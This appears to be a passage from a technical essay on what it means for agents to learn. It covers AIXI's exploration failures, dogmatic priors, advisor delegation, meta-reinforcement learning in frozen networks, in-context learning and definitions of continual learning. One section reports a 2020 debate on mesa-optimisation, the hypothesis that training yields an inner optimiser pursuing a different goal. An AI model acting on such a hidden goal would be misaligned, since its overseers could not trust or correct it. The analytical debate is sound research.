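With a constant discount factor, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy does exist. Lattimore and Hutter's agent lists all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it also begins a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. The bursts become rarer, so the agent loses less and less reward to them, but they also become longer, so it eventually discovers any important error in its model.

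### Why AIXI can stop exploring

According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal, because such agents may stop exploring. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always yields a reward of 1/2. Action 1 yields 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to action 1 never yielding a reward, and spreads the rest over all values of i, with later steps less likely.

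At step 0, trying action 1 is worthwhile. It has a 25% chance of yielding an immediate reward, and a plan that tries it once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for a plan that never tries it.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 never pays is now 102/103. If it never pays, another try is worth at most 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, because the agent gives up one reward of 1/2. If it does pay at some point, the try is worth at most 1. In total, that is at most

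(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes action 0 forever. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent will never observe it.

The planning horizon matters here because each try takes up the same share of the agent's remaining value, however old the agent is. With weights of 1/k², that share would shrink towards zero. Hutter's theorem implies that the Bayesian agent's value would then approach the best possible value, no matter when action 1 started to yield reward.

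### Priors that suppress exploration

Leike and Hutter prove that a bad prior can prevent exploration altogether. For any computable policy π, such as "always pull arm 1", they construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. For any small ε > 0, they then give AIXI a prior under which ν is 1/ε times as likely as ξ. Every computable environment still has positive weight, because ξ includes all of them.

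If ε = 0.1, the agent believes with probability 10/11 that pulling arm 2 even once will end all its rewards. Pulling arm 2 is therefore worth at most 1/11 to it, or about 0.09. If it expects arm 1 to win 30% of the time, it stays on arm 1, even if arm 2 would in fact win 90% of the time. More experience on arm 1 doesn't change the agent's belief about arm 2, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees there, so the odds between them stay at ten to one.

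In general, the agent follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. Leike and Hutter call a prior that causes this behavior a *dogmatic prior*. Such a prior can keep AIXI in any loop, or on any arm, that yields a small reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes that do not contain ξ by pairing each environment with a version that penalizes deviations from π.

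Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of its own future reward still converges to the truth. But its predictions about actions it never takes can remain wrong. So if a theorem assumes only that an agent is Bayes-optimal, with no condition on its prior or its environment class, the agent may never find out which of two arms is better.

Leike and Hutter think a dogmatic prior should count as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. Hutter's weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. In a suitable language, the program for ν is short, so ν gets a large weight. Legg–Hutter intelligence also depends on the language, and some language gives any computable policy, even "do nothing", nearly the highest possible score.

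Pareto optimality avoids priors, but it is too weak to distinguish good agents from bad ones in the class of all computable environments. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class. For any rival policy, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action where the two first differ, and 0 forever if it takes the rival's.

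### What exploration costs in a dangerous environment

An agent could avoid AIXI's problem if it never stopped exploring. But Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated.

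The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Then some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but one more try there would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent would do badly in that environment, so it wouldn't be strongly asymptotically optimal. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action that keeps being available infinitely often.

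Now suppose one of these courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent survives n tries with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.004% for n = 1,000 and goes to zero as n grows. The agent can escape this only if opportunities with at least some fixed chance of destruction eventually stop coming up. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

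Cohen and colleagues use the word "incapacitated" with real-world agents in mind, such as a person or an autopilot. They exclude cases like a chess program, which has lost nothing by being unable to destroy itself, because a real-world agent that lost every means of self-destruction would also lose most of its other abilities.

This changes how we might judge AIXI. Leike and Hutter treat too little exploration as a fundamental problem for Bayesian agents that discount the future. But they too doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, because it can require very dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In an environment with repeated dangers, an agent that meets the stronger learning criterion may well be worse off than one that doesn't.

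### One policy for each discount rate

Kosoy returns to measuring regret from the start, and says that an agent learns an environment if its regret grows more slowly than its planning horizon. With a constant discount factor γ, the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy multiplies discounted regret by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. The agent learns the environment if this rescaled regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

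The policy may be different for each γ, and Kosoy's own algorithm has to be adjusted to γ. A class of environments, or *hypothesis class*, is therefore learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has rescaled regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class.

The class with the 60/40 and 40/60 bandits is learnable, and the tally player works for every γ. The tally player's total regret never exceeds 3, so its rescaled regret is at most 3(1 − γ), which is 0.003 when γ = 0.999. The class with the two doors is not learnable, because rescaled regret is 1 − p in L and p in R for every γ, so the larger of the two is always at least 1/2.

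This criterion is about the whole family, so no single policy at a fixed γ can satisfy or violate it. The reduction still applies to each member, and a separate lookup table for each γ would satisfy the criterion just as well as any learner.

Kosoy writes that proofs of regret bounds usually avoid traps in one of two ways. Some assume that there are none. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or stop counting the later consequences of earlier mistakes. Kosoy instead gives the agent an extra action that lets an advisor make the current choice. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of choosing a long-term optimal action in every state.

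The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes an environment with finitely many states and what the advisor would do in it. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. It drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

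In the two-door example, the advisor would never open the right door in L or the left door in R. Neither door is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates, the advisor opens the good door, and regret is zero. Delegation makes the class learnable by changing its environments, each of which now includes an advisor whose choice reveals which door is good.

Kosoy proves that rescaled regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and that the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon grows from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the bound on regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises tenfold. Always delegating would not be enough. No arm of a bandit is a trap, so even an advisor who picks arms at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and an agent that always delegated to this advisor would never learn.

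Cohen and colleagues also let their agent, Mentee, leave exploration to a mentor. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability that it defers goes to zero over time. They prove that, in any computable environment, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided its planning horizon stays bounded. This guarantee is weaker than vanishing regret, because the mentor may be far from optimal, but it doesn't require a finite list of hypotheses or a finite number of states.

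## Neural networks that adapt after their weights are frozen

AIXI and Kosoy's agent learn about their environments using rules that a person wrote. A neural network can instead acquire such a rule during training and keep using it after training stops.

A network turns inputs into outputs through many weighted sums. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and its *activations* are the intermediate results, which change with every input. In a *recurrent* network, some activations also serve as inputs at the next step, so the network can carry information forward even when its weights are frozen. In the reduction, these activations are the agent state, and the weights are constants in the update rule ψ.

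Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell proved in 1990 that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use. A learning algorithm takes old weights and a new example and returns new weights. A large enough recurrent network can approximate that calculation and store the changing weights of the learner it imitates in its own activations.

This theorem shows only that suitable fixed weights exist. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell found such weights by ordinary training. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2001 method. In each episode, the network predicts the values of a new function from the same family. At each step, it receives an input x and the correct answer for the previous x. After enough episodes, its predictions for an unfamiliar function improve from step to step while its weights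 stay constant.

Two groups extended this method to reinforcement learning in November 2016. *RL^2* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) gives a recurrent network all the inputs that a reinforcement-learning algorithm would normally receive, including rewards and its own past actions. A slow, general-purpose algorithm trains the weights across many environments. The weights then encode a fast algorithm, and the activations store that algorithm's current state. On new environments, the trained network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees.

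Wang and colleagues at DeepMind call their version deep meta-reinforcement learning. They state the reduction themselves when they write that the agent's policy is fixed after training, and that the agent can still adapt because this policy depends on the history.

### Training a network to play bandits

The first experiment by Wang and colleagues uses two-armed bandits, with each arm's win rate drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After 100 pulls, the episode ends, the network's activations reset, and a new bandit replaces the old one. The network has 48 recurrent units. It receives its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull, and outputs a probability for each arm.

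A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights over 20,000 episodes, or two million pulls, to increase the total reward. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits. They trained with 100 settings, used half of the test episodes to pick the best five networks, and reported results on the other half. On average, these five had lower regret than Thompson sampling and a standard policy based on upper confidence bounds. A policy based on Gittins indices, which the researchers treated as optimal here, did better than the networks. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

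In bandit terms, the training distribution is a prior, and training searches for a policy with high average reward under it. We should therefore expect a successful network to behave like the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior, and to share its weaknesses on problems that are unlikely under the prior.

In a second set of experiments, the two win rates always add up to one. They are 0.9 and 0.1 in the "easy" version, 0.75 and 0.25 in the "medium" version, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the "hard" version. The better arm is chosen at random each time, so the hard version is exactly the class of the 60/40 and 40/60 bandits. In a fourth version, arm 1's win rate can be anything between 0 and 1.

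The tally player is optimal in all four versions because it learns the same amount from either arm whenever the rates add up to one. A network that had fully mastered any one version would therefore be optimal in the other three.

The trained networks partly fit this prediction. Those trained on the easy or medium version also did well on the hard and fourth versions, but those trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other three. Since the optimal policy is the same, training must have stopped before reaching it. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the hard version was difficult to learn from, which makes sense because a single result there gives little evidence about which arm is better.

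All the networks trained on correlated arms did worse on independent arms than the network trained on independent arms. A tally player using a pencil has the same problem, as we saw when arm 2 had a win rate of 0.9, so freezing the weights did not cause it.

Another experiment tests whether a network can learn to give up immediate reward for information. The network has five pulls on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. Arm 11 gives between 0.1 and 1, and its reward identifies the arm that gives 5. A player who searches the first ten arms for the good one collects 11 on average. A player who pulls arm 11 first and then the good arm four times averages 20.55, of which 0.55 comes from arm 11. The trained network pulled arm 11 once and then the good arm every time. Thompson sampling searched through the first ten arms, even when the researchers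 gave it the true prior.

### A learning rate that rises when the arms keep changing

The bandits described so far kept the same win rates for a whole episode. In their fourth experiment, Wang and colleagues let the win rates jump during the episode, often in some episodes and rarely in others. Only the network's rewards indicated which kind of episode it was in.

To describe how quickly the network responded to new results, they fitted a simple model called the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices. The model keeps an estimated value V for each arm and changes it after a reward r by

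V ← V + α(r − V)

The number α is the learning rate, so with α = 0.5 the estimate moves halfway towards each new result. The fitted α was higher in episodes with frequent jumps. As a check, the researchers fitted the same model to a player that used a constant α and recovered the constant. The network also had lower regret than the best player with a constant α.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) repeated this test in more detail, using a task that other researchers had given to people. They trained a network for 40,000 episodes of 200 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it for 400 more episodes. Each test episode had a stable half, in which the better arm stayed the same, and a volatile half, in which the arms swapped every 25 pulls. The fitted learning rate was higher in the volatile half, as it was for the human players.

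The reduction also covers learners that tune their own learning rate, and a fixed rule for updating beliefs is enough to produce such tuning. Suppose a player faces the 60/40 or the 40/60 bandit, and after every round the arms swap with probability s. Let b be the player's probability that arm 1 is currently better. If arm 1 wins, the player first applies Bayes' rule and then allows for a swap:

c = 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.4(1 − b))

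new b = (1 − s)c + s(1 − c)

If arm 1 loses, 0.6 and 0.4 change places in the first line.

When s is 0.1, an endless run of wins on arm 1 cannot raise b above about 0.76, since the arms may have just swapped. Three losses in a row then bring b below one half, and the player switches. When s is 0.01, b can rise to about 0.97, and the player then switches only after eight losses in a row. An observer who fitted a learning rate to each player's choices would get a higher rate when s is 0.1.

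If the player doesn't know s, it can also track probabilities for the possible values of s. After frequent reversals, it gives more probability to high values and switches more quickly. The updating rule stays the same, so this player's learning rate is just a feature of how its actions depend on the history.

Wang and colleagues stress that the fitted rates were orders of magnitude larger than the training rate of 0.00005. This comparison is of limited use, because one rate scales changes to an estimated payoff and the other scales changes to network weights. Still, the two processes clearly work at different speeds. Training needed thousands of episodes to produce a good player, which can then change its choices after a few pulls.

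### The dispute about what had emerged

In August 2020 these results set off a long online argument among people who work on AI safety. Adam Scholl had summarised an interview in which Matthew Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers, said that a second learning algorithm had emerged from the first without anyone designing it. According to this account, a second algorithm emerges whenever a system has memory, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training tasks resemble each other.

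Scholl took this as tentative evidence for *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser, perhaps with a goal different from the one it was trained on. If that happened easily in small networks, it might also happen in powerful ones, where a wrong goal could be dangerous.

Rohin Shah replied that the result followed from basic theory. A bandit player cannot do well without using its past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find policies that do well, so a network trained on bandits will have a policy that depends on its past rewards. For the same reason, the policy of a network trained to play Pong depends on the ball's position, and nobody finds that surprising. Shah accepted that the network had learned a learning algorithm and that the learning took place in the activations, but he objected to readers who had changed their minds about mesa-optimisation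 because of the result.

Evan Hubinger, who had helped to introduce the term "mesa-optimiser", agreed with Shah that the experiments were not evidence about the network's internal structure. He had earlier called the work of Duan and colleagues one of the closest things to an example, but left open whether it was one. He counted a system as a mesa-optimiser only if it searched internally, which good play on a bandit does not show.

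Scholl answered that one of the experiments did bear on internals. That experiment used the *two-step task*, in which each of two actions usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other one. In the version Wang and colleagues used in 2016, action 1 leads to stage A with probability 0.75 and action 2 does so with probability 0.25. One stage gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent has to find out which stage is which.

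Suppose the agent first chooses action 2, which happens to lead to stage A, and stage A gives a reward. The agent should then switch to action 1, because stage A is now the better stage with probability 0.9 and action 1 is the usual way to reach it. The chance of a reward is 0.66 with action 1 and 0.34 with action 2. A player who just repeats rewarded actions would choose action 2 again, but the trained network switched in such cases. Neuroscientists usually read this pattern as a sign of planning with an internal model of the task, although the algorithm that trained the network used no such model.

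This pattern is weak evidence of planning. A list with the entry "after action 2, stage A and a reward, choose action 1" gives the same behaviour. So does a player that tracks which stage is currently better and has one favourite action for each case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

Abram Demski tried to distinguish search from control, which the argument had conflated. A system that searches generates possible actions or plans, evaluates them and picks one. A system that controls, such as a thermostat, pushes the world towards some outcome without comparing alternatives. The bandit results were not evidence that the network searched, but Demski was still concerned because a controller that learns can also behave in new and clever ways.

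He was also unsure where learning begins, and gave the example of a weather forecaster that only ever predicts the future from the past. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster that sees the first rainy day will predict a second, and nobody would call this learning. If longer wet spells are more likely to continue, its forecasts for rainy days improve as a wet spell goes on. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good forecaster has to work out the current pattern from recent days, and it starts to look like a general learner.

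Hubinger then argued that networks would learn to adapt internally because the training algorithm can change the weights only after the network has acted and received its reward. If choosing a good action requires drawing some conclusion first, the network itself has to draw it. Another participant objected that the training algorithm could, in principle, update the weights after every observation, so the weights could store anything the network needed to remember for the next step. Hubinger's argument therefore holds for whatever the network must work out within one step, but it does not explain why memory from step to step should be in the activations. That depends on how training works in practice, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments the weights changed far too slowly to track a single bandit.

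Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate claims about behaviour from claims about internals.

| Claim about a frozen network | What it concerns | How well the bandit experiments support it |
|---|---|---|
| It plays better late in an episode than early | Behaviour | Directly shown |
| Its activations carry what it found out | Internals | Follows, because nothing else in the network changes |
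| Its activations amount to a Bayesian's belief state | Internals | Needs a comparison of internal states |
| It searches through possible plans | Internals | Not shown, since a stored list could act the same way |
| It would pursue some other goal in new situations | Behaviour outside training | Not tested |

Shah was right that the first two rows are unsurprising if we already know that the network plays well. If the frozen network has low average regret on these bandits, its actions must depend on past rewards, and that dependence is all that "it learned to learn" adds about its behaviour. The third and fourth rows are about how its actions come to depend on those rewards, which good play alone cannot establish.

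### Comparing internal states

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and co-authors (2020) trained recurrent networks on prediction and bandit problems for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost like the optimal agents.

Mikulik and co-authors then treated each agent as a machine with internal states. The state of a Bayesian agent playing a two-armed bandit, for instance, consists of the wins and losses on each arm. The network's state is its list of activations. One machine *simulates* another if we can translate the states of one into states of the other so that matching states give similar outputs and lead to matching states after both machines receive the same new observation. The researchers fitted such translations and found that the trained networks and the Bayes-optimal agents could approximately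 simulate each other's computations.

Being able to translate in both directions between the network's states and the Bayesian's is much stronger evidence than good play. If a player remembers its entire history, we can translate each of its states into counts of wins and losses. But we can't translate the counts back, because they don't determine the order of events. For example, "arm 1 won, then lost" and "arm 1 lost, then won" give the same counts. If both translations work, the network must have discarded roughly the same information as the Bayesian.

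A match of this kind concerns what the agent keeps in its state, not how it chooses an action from that state, so it still doesn't show that the network searches. An agent that looks ahead through all possible futures and an agent that has a stored preference for each pair of counts would both pass the test.

Wang and colleagues had found some related evidence in 2018. When the two win rates added up to one, the network's activations after 100 pulls lay roughly along a single curve, as we would expect if the network mainly stored one number, like the tally. In the experiment with stable and volatile periods, 37% of the network's units tracked how volatile the bandit was at the time. Suppressing the two units that tracked volatility most closely lowered the fitted learning rate, so these units affected how fast the network adapted and didn't merely correlate with volatility.

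### The context of a language model as its history

A language model is a network that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far, called the *context*. Companies usually deploy these models with frozen weights, so the weights define the fixed policy and the context is the history. If the context contains three sentences with their translations and a fourth without one, the model may continue with a translation of the fourth. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

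Most language models are *transformers*. The networks in the bandit experiments had to compress the past into a fixed set of recurrent activations, but a transformer can use everything in its context at each new token. Its agent state is therefore a window of recent history, one of the options on Murphy's list. Demski argued that this difference shouldn't affect how we describe the result. If a recurrent network that improves with frozen weights has learned something, so has a transformer that improves as its context grows.

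A recurrent network that follows a deterministic rule has no advantage in principle over a large enough transformer, because its activations are a function of the history and the transformer could recompute them from the context. A recurrent network can have an advantage when it uses private random numbers. Suppose an agent has to choose a secret number z, announce f(z), and later reveal z, where f is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. A recurrent agent can store z in its activations, while an agent that sees only the public transcript would have to recover z from f(z).

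The reduction still gives this second agent a policy by weighting every seed that fits the history, as with the player who flips a coin before the first round. But no computer could do this calculation in time. So two agents can have the same policy in theory while only one can execute it. Letting the agent store z in private memory and read it later solves the problem.

### Does in-context adaptation generalise?

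When a model does well after a few examples, it may have worked out a new rule from them, or it may have recognised a task it already knew from training. The second is sometimes called *task location*. The tally player does only task location, because it knows both bandits in advance and just has to find out which one it is facing.

The distinction is a matter of degree, because in both cases the agent narrows down a class of possible tasks, and that class can be small or large. Wang and colleagues give an intermediate example. On each trial, their network saw two photographs and had to turn towards one of them. One photograph was worth +1 throughout the episode and the other −1, while their positions varied. After training, the best networks chose correctly from the second trial on, even with photographs from a set of 1,000 that had never appeared in training. The network had to find out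 which photograph in each new pair was rewarded, but the rule that the same one stays rewarded throughout an episode came from training. Even with the better of two network designs and the best training settings, only 43% of training runs reached top performance.

We can check whether a model does more than locate a task by testing it on unfamiliar tasks and changing the examples in ways that shouldn't matter. Adrian de Wynter did this on a large scale with language models in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025). He argues that in-context learning satisfies a mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can show how well it works. His tests control for memorised material, prompt wording and differences between the examples in the prompt and the test questions.

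Accuracy generally improved with more examples, and with many examples it depended less on the choice of model or the style of the prompt. But the models were sensitive to shifts between the examples and the test questions, particularly when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also did well on some tasks and badly on others that were formally very similar. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning works but has limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

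The study only covers models that were available in 2025, and later ones may do better. Its results fit the pattern in the bandit experiments, where a frozen network learned quickly if a new problem had the structure of its training problems and poorly if it didn't. In a theorem about competence, the environment class therefore matters more than the word "learning". A model can learn in context from every task in one class and fail on another that looks almost the same mathematically.

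### Context length and external notes

A transformer's context has a maximum length. If it holds 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it can store about 1.7 million bits. This is far more than the few bits a bandit player needs, but a transformer that sees only its context is still a finite automaton, so the earlier results about finite memory apply to it.

How a long history affects such an agent depends on how the agent uses the space in its context. Suppose a player in the 60/40 bandit keeps the last 100 results in its context and pulls the arm they favour, flipping a coin if they are balanced. Random fluctuations lead it to the wrong arm about 2.2% of the time. This rate never improves, so the player loses about 4,400 wins over a million rounds. The tally player with only 70 values loses at most 3.2 wins over the same period. A player that sees only the latest results would do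 far better to keep a running tally in its context and copy it forward than to rely on the results themselves.

Many language-model agents can write to files and read them later, which lets them adapt while their weights stay fixed. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied the same kind of external memory, using bits instead of text. A theorem about the internals of a competent agent might therefore hold for the model and its files together but not for the model alone.

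How much notes help also depends on how well the model uses them. It may record a useful fact and later fail to look it up, or record a wrong conclusion and keep relying on it.

### What a weight update adds

Some methods do change the weights while the model is in use. In *test-time training*, the model takes a few training steps on the material it is given before it answers. This can be close to in-context learning, as a small example shows.

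Suppose a model predicts y as w·x, and its single weight w starts at w₀. It sees some examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. One training step with learning rate η, which reduces half the squared error, changes the weight to

w₁ = w₀ + η · [ sum over i of (y_i − w₀x_i) · x_i ]

The prediction for a new input x is then

w₁x = w₀x + η · [ sum over i of (y_i − w₀x_i) · x_i · x ]

We can read the second line as an instruction for a model whose weight never changes. The model compares the new input with each earlier one, multiplies each result by the error on that earlier example, and adds the products. With w₀ = 0, η = 0.2 and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the training step gives w₁ = 2, which predicts 6 for x = 3. The frozen model computes 0.2 · (2 · 1 · 3 + 4 · 2 · 3), which is also 6.

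*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) shows that a simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that compares the current token with earlier ones, can carry out this calculation exactly. We therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether a weight has changed. The result doesn't show that large language models do the same thing internally.

In practice the two methods often give different answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek et al., 2025) compared them on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. With ten worked examples in the context, a model answered 50.5% of the questions correctly. When it was also trained briefly on the same ten examples, it answered 57.8% correctly. The model received no additional information, so the improvement came from training on the examples.

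Other methods handle long contexts by updating the weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon et al., 2025) describes a model that attends only to a limited window of recent tokens. The model keeps training on next-token prediction as it processes the text, so its weights retain some of the information that has left the window. Tandon and colleagues also train the starting weights so that these later updates work well, much as Wang and colleagues trained weights to make good use of changing activations.

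*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and co-authors at Google, treats this as the general case. It describes a model and its training algorithm as a single system of nested learning problems, each updated at its own rate. Activations change with every token and ordinary weights change only in training, but a designer can add parts that change at rates in between, as in the paper's own architecture, Hope. On this view, weights and activations differ only in how fast they change, and the reduction leads to the same conclusion.

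If we count the whole system as the policy, a model that trains during use by a fixed procedure is like Kumar and colleagues' price predictor. Its changing weights are agent state, and a competence premise stated only in terms of regret applies to it as it would to any other policy.

Updating the weights can still make a large practical difference, because it changes how much the agent can store and how much computation it uses to process its experience. A billion adjustable weights of 16 bits each hold up to 16 billion bits, about 10,000 times as much as the context in the earlier example. They also persist after the context is cleared. Researchers who argue that deployed systems need continual learning often have these advantages in mind. The advantages matter to a theorem only if its premise limits the agent's memory or computing time, or requires the agent to do well over histories longer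 than its context.

Ordinary retraining differs from all these methods because the update rule includes the decisions of a company's staff. The company collects conversations, the staff choose which ones to use, and a model with new weights is released a few months later. As with the operator who edits a player's counters, any competence we find over the years then belongs to the company and its models together.

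## Definitions of learning in continual reinforcement learning

Weight updates, changing activations and regular retraining can all make an agent's actions depend on its history, so none of them can define learning. *Continual reinforcement learning* studies agents that keep learning for as long as they run. Some researchers in this field accept that an agent is just a function from histories to actions, and have tried to define which of these functions learn.

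### Improvement over time

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, says that continual learning aims to improve performance over time. It counts changes to an agent's stored memories or weights as learning. Improvement is a sensible aim, but it is a poor definition of learning.

Suppose a script pulls arm 2 of the 60/40 bandit for 100 rounds and then arm 1 forever. Its chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although it would pull the same arms whatever the outcomes. The tally player that breaks ties towards arm 1 wins the first round with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.52. Its chance of winning never exceeds that of its first round, because 0.6 is the highest available.

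Averaging over a class of bandits helps. If the 60/40 and 40/60 bandits are equally likely, any player that ignores its history, including the script, has an average chance of 0.5 of winning each round. The tally player's average chance starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.6.

But an agent may also have to learn just to avoid getting worse. In a variant of Kumar and colleagues' coin game, each coin has a fixed probability at every step of being replaced by a new one of unknown bias. A good player's win rate levels off, even though the player still has to learn about each new coin. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy frozen after training fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

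### Plasticity

We could instead say that an agent learns if its past observations affect its actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure this influence and call it *plasticity*. Write H for uncertainty in bits, so that a fair coin flip has H = 1. Over the first n steps in one environment, an agent's plasticity is

sum over i of [ H(action i, given earlier actions) − H(action i, given earlier actions and observations) ]

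For a class of environments, we take the highest value from any single environment in it. The paper's definition also allows other time windows. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on this definition.

The script has zero plasticity because we can predict all its actions without seeing any observations. The same is true of every policy that depends only on the time or on its own past actions.

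Robbins's player, which stays after a win and switches after a loss, has very high plasticity. If we know only which arms it has pulled so far in the 60/40 bandit, our uncertainty about its next pull is about 0.97 bits, the same as for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Seeing the last result removes all of that uncertainty, so the player's plasticity grows by about 0.97 bits every round. The tally player's plasticity stays below a fixed number of bits however long the game lasts, because its pulls soon become easy to predict. The tally player, which finds the better arm, is therefore much less plastic than Robbins's player, which keeps going back to the worse one.

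Even a plain reactive policy can have high plasticity. If a lamp turns red or green at random, an agent that presses left on red and right on green gains one bit of plasticity per step. Abel and colleagues intend plasticity to measure influence of any kind. In one of their examples, a mouse moves along a row of rooms with lights, and its plasticity can be highest in the room where the light flickers at random and the mouse has no control over it.

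Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, adapt plasticity to risk-aware agents. One of their requirements for continual learning is that this version of plasticity be positive infinitely often. This excludes agents that eventually stop responding to their observations, but an agent that reads a lamp forever still seems to qualify.

Plasticity can also be zero when an agent learns, because every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. Suppose arm 1 always wins in one bandit and arm 2 always wins in another. Robbins's player finds the winning arm by the second round, but its plasticity is zero in each bandit and therefore zero for the class. If a hidden coin flip picks the bandit, the same player's plasticity is one bit, which is the information it needs to identify the winning arm.

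Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures how observations influence the agent's choice among a given list of policies. If the rule "left on red, right on green" is on the list, the lamp-reading agent follows one listed policy throughout and scores zero. This seems closer to what people mean by learning, but the score now depends on which policies are listed.

### Switching between base policies

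In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, their paper of 2023, Abel and colleagues had already built a definition of learning on such a list. They call it an *agent basis*, and any non-empty set of policies will do. A *learning rule* σ is a function that picks one of these base policies after each history. The basis *generates* an agent π in a given environment if some learning rule reproduces everything the agent does there:

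π(h) = σ(h)(h) for every realizable history h

Here σ(h) is the base policy picked after h, and σ(h)(h) is what that policy does after h. The agent *reaches* the basis if, after some realizable history h, it agrees with a single base policy b from then on:

π(h, then h′) = b(h, then h′) for every realizable continuation h′

We can then describe the agent as having searched through the basis and stopped. If the basis generates the agent but the agent never reaches it, the agent is a *continual learning agent* relative to that basis. The search is only a way of describing behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to store a list of policies or compare them.

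The paper also defines when a problem is continual. A designer has a set of available agents and a measure of performance. The basis must be a smaller set of these agents that generates all of them. The problem is continual relative to the basis if none of the best available agents ever reaches the basis.

For a bandit with two arms, the basis can be the two constant policies, "always arm 1" and "always arm 2". They generate every deterministic player, since the learning rule can pick whichever constant policy matches the player's next pull. They don't generate a player who flips a coin every round, because neither base policy acts at random.

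| Player in the 60/40 bandit | Chance of winning | Plasticity | Search over the constant policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | Stays at 0.6 | Zero | Over before round 1 |
| Arm 2 for 100 rounds, then arm 1 | Rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | Zero | Ends after round 100 |
| Arm 1 and arm 2 in turn | Alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 | Zero | Never ends |
| Each arm 50 times, then the better one forever | About 0.6 after round 100 | Positive | Ends after round 100 |
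| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 0.52 from round 2 | Positive | Never ends |
| Tally, ties to arm 1 | Dips, then approaches 0.6 | Positive | Never ends |

The player that alternates between the arms counts as a continual learning agent, although it ignores everything it observes. It qualifies because a learning rule may use any feature of the history, including its length. We could exclude such players by also requiring that observations influence the choice of base policy, as in the variant of plasticity above.

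The last row follows because the definition considers every possible continuation, however unlikely, and a long enough run of bad results would always make the tally player switch again. This may also be surprising, since the player ends up on arm 1 for good with probability 1. Abel and colleagues suggest variants in which an agent counts as having stopped if it matches a base policy with probability 1, or matches one only approximately. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent reaches a basis.

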